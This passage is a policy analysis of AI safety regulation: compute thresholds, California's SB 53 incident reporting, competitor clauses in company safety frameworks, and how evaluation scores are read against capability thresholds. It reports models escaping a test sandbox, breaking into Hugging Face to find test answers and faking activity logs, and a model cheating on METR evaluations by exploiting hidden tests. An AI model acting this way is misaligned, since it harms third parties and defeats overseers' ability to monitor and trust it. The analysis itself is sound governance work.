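Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by this estimate. That is a third of the European cut-off and about 3 per cent of the Californian one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Less than two years later, DeepSeek-V3 outscored the original GPT-4 on many standard tests with about a sixth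 of the training compute.

New models can also take less computing to train than older ones from the same company. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued for three years, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations would require about 4.4 × 10²⁴. A cut-off set at 10²⁶ because of that ability would then exempt new models that had it.

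Much of the recent improvement in AI models has come after initial training. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to techniques that include refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power as it generates an answer. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) toward a model's computing total, but not the computing spent on answers. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations therefore stays outside the law even if it spends a week on a problem, which may let it solve much harder problems than it could in a second. The H20 chip benefited from a similar gap, because the export rule measured what matters most in training but not what matters in use.

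Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, creates another gap. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below either cut-off. If some of those tokens are answers from a much larger model, the small one can acquire abilities that took far more computing to develop. The AI Act's preamble counts computing used to generate synthetic training data, which includes producing the answers but not training the larger model. SB 53's list does not mention synthetic data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

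At a California hearing in August 2026, Kyla Guru of the AI company Anthropic said that one model involved in her company's recent security incidents was not a frontier model, and she asked whether lawmakers should lower the threshold (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She also described attackers who split an operation into simple steps, give some of them to less capable models that anyone can download, and return to a frontier model to finish. Rules that apply to each model separately may not cover every part of such an attack.

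Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also cover many harmless ones, and the threshold would need lowering again as methods improve. The Frontier Model Forum's suggestion of using compute only as a first filter fits the evidence better, but someone must then be able to add the dangerous models that the filter misses. The Commission has that power, while California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

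### When an incident counts

SB 53 contains another kind of cut-off, one set in harm. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

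- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

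The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from software combinations that include the model, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

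The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the system that separated their test environment from the internet, and escaped through it. They inferred that the test's answers might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its systems to look for them. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

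A month later, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Similar breaches by models from Anthropic and Meta did not meet it either.

Most of Snow's conclusion follows from the text. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The category for deception is harder to rule out. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for tests may not apply. The answer would then depend on whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. Snow spoke before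 METR published its findings, and his office may have had little evidence of deception at the time.

Before lawmakers weakened the bill in September 2025, it would have been easier to trigger, because some of its categories did not require actual harm. Harm is a poor trigger for a law meant to give early warning. If AI models broke out of their test environments 20 times a year and one breakout in 1,000 injured somebody, a rule that counted only injuries would produce its first report after about 50 years on average. A rule that counted all breakouts would produce 20 reports in the first year, and the state could learn from them which safeguards fail and how often.

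The reason to keep the definition narrow is to exclude minor events. An agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one, and companies may write reports defensively if each might lead to a penalty. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But an intrusion that lasted days and reached another company's servers was not minor, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that the law's high thresholds left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about such attacks.

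New York's legislature chose a lower trigger. Its bill covered listed events that provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. These included a model acting without a user's request, and a spokesperson for the bill's author said the events did not need to have caused harm yet. An escape like the one in July could plausibly have met that definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered it too. New York's bill also gave developers only 72 hours to report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

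An incident below SB 53's threshold can still break other laws. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. But officials use these powers after an incident has happened, and the 15 attorneys general had to base their letter on public reports. OpenAI had disclosed the incident itself, and it chose which outside investigators to admit and what they could examine.

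### Proposals to change California's law

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection throughout development against models that get around a company's internal security.

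A duty to monitor would fill a gap that a lower reporting threshold would leave open, because SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. The attorneys general say that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The proposed wording also depends on what the conduct could do, so it would apply before any injury occurred. But it is still narrow, and might not cover a model that took over another company's computers for its own calculations without reaching confidential information. The sentence that Engadget quotes calls for monitoring but does not mention reporting the findings.

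The request came ten days before the legislative session ended. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* gives the end date as 31 August, and The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. In September Newsom signed two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The bills restore some of the outside scrutiny that lawmakers had removed from SB 53, but an audit framework does not change which incidents a developer must report. In November Singer and colleagues still listed the reporting of "sufficient information on serious incidents" among the things California needed to secure.

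## On what conditions do AI companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks and can include escape clauses. Several companies have included a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards because another developer's are weaker. Air pollution law has no close equivalent, such as a rule letting a refinery switch off its filters once a neighboring refinery has done so.

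The clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took some account of competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon said little more than that they consider what a model adds to tools already available.

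Marginal risk is often a sensible measure, but it depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so new releases don't change the baseline. When the baseline is competitors' current models, each release of a dangerous model raises it, so the next dangerous model adds less risk and looks safer.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

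Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example, as Williams and colleagues quote it, was "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that "imminent global catastrophe" was likely unless somebody stopped it. AI also had to be useful in defending against the threat, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

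In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency condition with a much more ordinary one. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

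In the 2024 version, the other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe, and a forecast about its next model could be enough. Instead of consulting governments beforehand, Anthropic would lobby one of them. Its reason for loosening its restrictions also changed, from helping to stop somebody dangerous in 2023 to the view that keeping the restrictions would achieve little. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not include the broader clause among its eleven "most notable changes" for the 2024 version.

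Until early 2026, the clause was an exception to a strict rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

### Version 3.0 and Appendix A

Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that rule. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

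The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry depends on the capability. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, and it expects to meet the industry recommendation too. The gap is much wider for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models be able to argue strongly that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings. Anthropic could complete all of these useful steps and still be unable to make that argument.

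An appendix on competitors, already in version 3.0, restores part of the stricter standard under certain conditions. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, sets out three scenarios.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
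| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

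Anthropic considers models "highly capable" if they could replace its entire research and engineering staff at up to about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably include the automation of research. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Both commitments to delay apply only once this threshold is reached, so they do not cover a model that helps with weapons but cannot automate research.

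The threshold may no longer be far off. In November the research organisation METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That finding alone would not establish that the threshold had been met, because Anthropic's test also requires a doubling over the best earlier pace.

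The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. The second commitment does not apply if even one competitor is careless, because the evidence of strong safety measures must cover all of them. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of having such measures, the chance that all four had them would be only 66 per cent. Anthropic added in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the table, but it reserves that decision for itself.

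The change also reversed the effect of doubt. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic had no ground for lowering its safeguards if it knew too little about its competitors, whereas under the appendix the same ignorance leaves it with no duty to delay. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and promises to use its best judgement. Moving the burden of proof can matter more than the wording of the standard, as with the sewage works whose operator gets the benefit of the doubt.

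Anthropic has added some checks on its own reasoning. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This is stricter than the 2024 clause, though everyone involved in the approval is part of Anthropic's own governance.

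GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but it also raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first framework, of 2023, had no competitor clause. The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers the case where another developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two thresholds, without safeguards comparable to its own. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area of capability, provided that it:

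- assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer whose conduct it cited. OpenAI also cannot relax its safeguards on an unconfirmed suspicion about a competitor. But it counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A change that led to many smaller harms could therefore pass the test of overall risk.

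OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the clause applies if a competitor "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a system that a competitor has only developed. This small discrepancy matters because outsiders can at least test a released model.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge that judgement publicly or to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In principle, a careless competitor could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards on a new model without announcing an adjustment. The group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the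 final decision, which the board can reverse.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that covers its legal duties in California and the EU, has no competitor clause. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so a competitor's conduct might still influence that decision. But if OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the voluntary framework, it would still have to justify the result under the legal one.

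The 2025 clause may not last. In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it was still classifying its Astra model under the existing framework, according to its *Path to Astra*. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out new steps, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

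### Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a provision on security, meaning the protection of a model's weights from theft. Under this provision, Google DeepMind may adjust the recommended level of security if, for example, a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

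This clause is the easiest to defend, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, and Google DeepMind can download that model to test whether it is equally capable. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice seems to allow this kind of comparison with open models for security, but it is less clear whether a company may use it for other safeguards. The best case for the clause covers only models that can be downloaded, but Google DeepMind's phrase "publicly available" could also describe a model that people can use online but cannot download.

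Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison in the threshold itself, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the "critical" level, at which development should stop, only if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model".

Suppose two companies build models that could each guide an attacker through the same plot. Neither model is unique, so neither reaches Meta's threshold, even though the plot would be impossible if neither model were available. EPA's old "but for" test for smoky days used similar reasoning, but it worked against the party seeking relief, while Meta's test works in the company's favour. Meta's test also leaves little for the public to see, because a model that never reaches the threshold never requires the safeguards, whereas OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing its own.

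### The companies' case

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

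Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he writes, those companies become much more interested in it. He still wants governments and companies to slow development down together.

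OpenAI gives the narrower reason that a competitor's dangerous release limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also said that it had paused training of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

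OpenAI's new monitoring of training runs adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On the same hardware, a 100-day run would take about 120 days.

These arguments are better grounds for letting a company avoid a long pause that its competitors don't join than for lowering safeguards in general. A company that refuses to help users build weapons can still train new models, so it doesn't have to let others set the pace of development. Recent events also suggest that a leading developer can withstand a short delay. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It said the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Nobody knows whether it could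 withstand a delay of a year.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to the front to set an example causes others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

### What a company would have to know

To use a competitor clause properly, a company needs to establish that another model has crossed a threshold, that the other model's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably.

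Companies find it hard to determine whether even their own models have reached a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. A competitor's model is harder to assess because the company may have only published test results, which may come from different tests or overstate the model's abilities. If the company overestimates the competitor's model, it will think the clause applies when it does not.

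Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside. Developers keep some of them secret, and a model's answers do not reveal all the checks around it. Two companies may also achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, and that bias and commercial pressure may lead them to overrate their own and underrate a competitor's. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, which helps, but a company has little reason to cooperate if another may use the result to excuse weaker safeguards.

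Even a company with perfect information could increase the total risk by lowering its safeguards. Suppose that a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model. A second company can lower its safeguards without adding to the danger only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable, and the third unlikely because models have different strengths. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told California's legislators about attackers who were already dividing their work between models.

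The argument fails more clearly for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. If a model without a certain safeguard gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000, a company with 100 million users that drops the safeguard adds about 1,000 cases, however many people a competitor has already harmed.

### Two risks of 1 per cent

Williams and colleagues also consider models that might escape human control. They write that if one such model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two could double that chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.99 per cent (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). The chance would stay at 1 per cent only if the two risks overlapped completely, as with a terrorist who needs only one model and would succeed with either. It could exceed 1.99 per cent if escaped models helped each other.

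The same arithmetic can test OpenAI's argument. Suppose that a careful company's safeguards cut its own risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while a careless competitor stays at 1 per cent. The total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.999), or about 1.10 per cent. OpenAI is right that the competitor limits what the careful company can achieve, since the company cannot bring the total below 1 per cent by changing its own models. But if the careful company drops its safeguards, the total rises to 1.99 per cent. The safeguards therefore remove 0.89 of a percentage point, almost as much as the 0.90 they would remove if the competitor did not exist.

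The careful company's safeguards would not lose half their value until the competitor's risk reached 50 per cent. A danger that large resembles the "imminent global catastrophe" in Anthropic's 2023 policy. If the risks are independent, the arithmetic therefore supports that clause, the oldest and narrowest, better than the ones that replaced it.

Anthropic's argument about pace is different because it assumes that one company's restraint makes the others more dangerous. Suppose that a careful company and its competitor each pose a risk of 1 per cent. The careful company has no safeguards ready, so it must either continue at that risk or stop. If it continues, the total risk is 1.99 per cent. Stopping would make the world less safe only if it nearly doubled the competitor's risk, to more than 1.99 per cent. That could happen if, for instance, the competitor had been relying on the careful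 company's safety research. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of this effect, so the argument shows only that stopping might do harm.

### One careless developer

Small increases also add up. If ten developers each accept an independent risk of 1 per cent, the combined risk is 9.6 per cent, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of this problem, which it calls "risk creep".

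The decline could also be sudden, because a competitor clause lets the least responsible developer set the standard for every company that has such a clause. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is a partial defence. If the careless developer's risk is 5 per cent, a company at 0.1 per cent could let its own rise to 4.9 per cent and still be more protective, but the combined risk would rise from 5.1 to 9.7 per cent. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, ought to rule this out, but OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

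Older industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but they usually choose a safer benchmark. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

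A court might not accept this argument either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI company that had recognised a danger, guarded against it and then dropped the safeguard would also find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

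## How do test scores count towards an AI capability threshold?

Before a company can decide that its own model or a competitor's has reached a capability threshold, someone has to test the model and interpret the scores. Those scores depend on how many attempts the model gets, whether testers report its average or its best result, and which runs they leave out. Air standards depend on similar choices, which EPA sets out in its regulations for fine particles. AI companies seldom write these choices into their thresholds, so testers make them separately for each test.

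### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model breaks into a protected computer in 5 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If a company set its threshold at 50 per cent success, the model would be far below it when scored on its average, but far above it when scored on the best of 100 attempts.

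Which score is more relevant depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the user. A hacker can often see at once which attempt worked, so the best-of-many score better reflects the real danger, unless the failed attempts alert the defenders. Someone with 100 poison recipes, five of which work, may be unable to tell which five, and a recipe picked at random has only a 5 per cent chance of working. The average score is the right measure for accidents, because the expected number of harmful answers is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses.

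The 99.4 per cent figure also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model can average 5 per cent on 20 tasks by always solving one and never solving the other 19, and its best-of-100 score would still be 5 per cent. A single published average would be the same for this model and for one with a 5 per cent chance on every task, but results for each task would show the difference.

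In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

A perfect score on a small test can also mislead. If a safeguard blocks all 20 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 14 per cent, because a safeguard that bad would block 20 in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰). At 95 per cent confidence, the test rules out only rates higher than that. Testers would need 299 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 1 per cent. As with sewage samples, when the test is small, testers must choose between failing safe models and passing dangerous ones.

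The same bound applies to a model that fails a dangerous task 20 times out of 20. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 95 per cent of the time.

### Cut-offs set as benchmark scores

xAI's and Magic's frameworks use benchmark scores for different purposes. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Its lying rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model stays honest under pressure.

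Magic, which builds coding models, set a threshold in its 2024 policy of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. If a model scored higher, the company had to adopt a full set of tests for dangerous abilities before developing the model much further or releasing it.

Skill at programming puzzles is only loosely related to skill at making weapons, but that matters less for Magic's purpose because a false alarm only leads to more testing. A bigger difficulty is that the benchmark's compilers keep adding problems, so a score of 50 per cent may represent different levels of ability on different editions.

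xAI's cut-off concerns what a model will do rather than what it can do, so it mostly measures the safeguards. A model that answers just under 5 per cent of restricted queries complies, yet a user who could make 100 independent attempts at the same question would almost certainly get an answer. The number of test queries matters as well. Twenty refusals out of 20 would not establish that a model was within the limit, since the true answer rate could be nearly three times as high. As with the sewage works, it would take 59 clean results in a row to show compliance with 95 per cent confidence.

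Outsiders can check a company's verdict more easily against numbers like these than against a phrase such as "meaningfully assist", provided the company publishes its results. The numbers would be more informative if the company also fixed the number of attempts and the confidence required.

### Runs in which the model cheats

The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

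METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

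| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A developer with a 50-hour threshold would conclude that Sol was below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the other two rules.

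METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. They all depend on how well METR detected the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of the prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is well beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

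The usual rule, which counts a cheating run as a failure, has a further weakness. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so the score may understate its ability. But counting the run as a success would credit the model with work it did not do. The meaning of a run also depends on the threshold. If the threshold concerns hacking, finding a flaw in the test environment is direct evidence of that ability, even if it shows little about the model's ordinary programming.

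METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. The judgement is reasonable, but it depends more on OpenAI's figures than on METR's own test. METR avoided the worst problem in Flint, where officials removed two samples after seeing the results, because it had a usual rule and published the outcome under all three treatments.

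### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains more of these rules than most, particularly in its test for a doubled pace of progress. Anthropic defines the doubling in four parts:

- The level is twice the baseline rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities".
- The baseline is the higher of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
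- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example. If developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient in a normal year, they achieve a ninefold scale-up. Two normal years produce an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), so a developer progressing at double speed achieves that in one year.

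Progress compounds, so an 18-fold scale-up in a year would not be double the normal pace, at which it would take only about 1.3 years. Doubling the researchers' output would not be enough either. If that doubled the pace at which methods improved, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year instead of threefold. With computing power still tripling, the total would be 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal pace. Version 3.0 of the policy could be read as meaning either progress or productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress.

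Averaging the baseline makes this threshold easier to reach, whereas averaging usually allows some high readings to exceed a limit without breaching it. Suppose a capability index rose by 6, 12 and 6 points over three generations of equal length. If the baseline were the fastest single generation, progress would have to reach 24 points per generation to count as doubled. With the three-generation average of 8 as the baseline, 16 points would be enough, so the safeguards would be required sooner.

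The policy sets no minimum period for the doubled pace. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's measures did not show a "sustained" doubling attributable to AI. The requirement that the trend should lead to further acceleration gives some support for the word "sustained", but it does not specify how many months of fast progress Anthropic would need to see.

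### A score of 1.88 against a level of 2

In an 11-week study between August and October 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

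The figure depends on which models METR counted. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

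It makes sense to include the unreleased models, because a company's best internal models can speed up its research before they are released. It is less clear whether to include competitors' models. "AI aggregate capabilities" could mean progress at Anthropic or across the industry, and which meaning applies might determine whether the pace was close to the threshold or well below it.

METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that progress around then may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier stretch of three generations was 10 per cent faster than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.7.

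Attributing the acceleration to AI was less of an obstacle. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, giving a pace of about 1.7 from AI alone. But the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, so Anthropic would not have to subtract the share due to other causes.

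Staff surveys gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is not the same as the pace of the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's sample size and the way its questions were framed.

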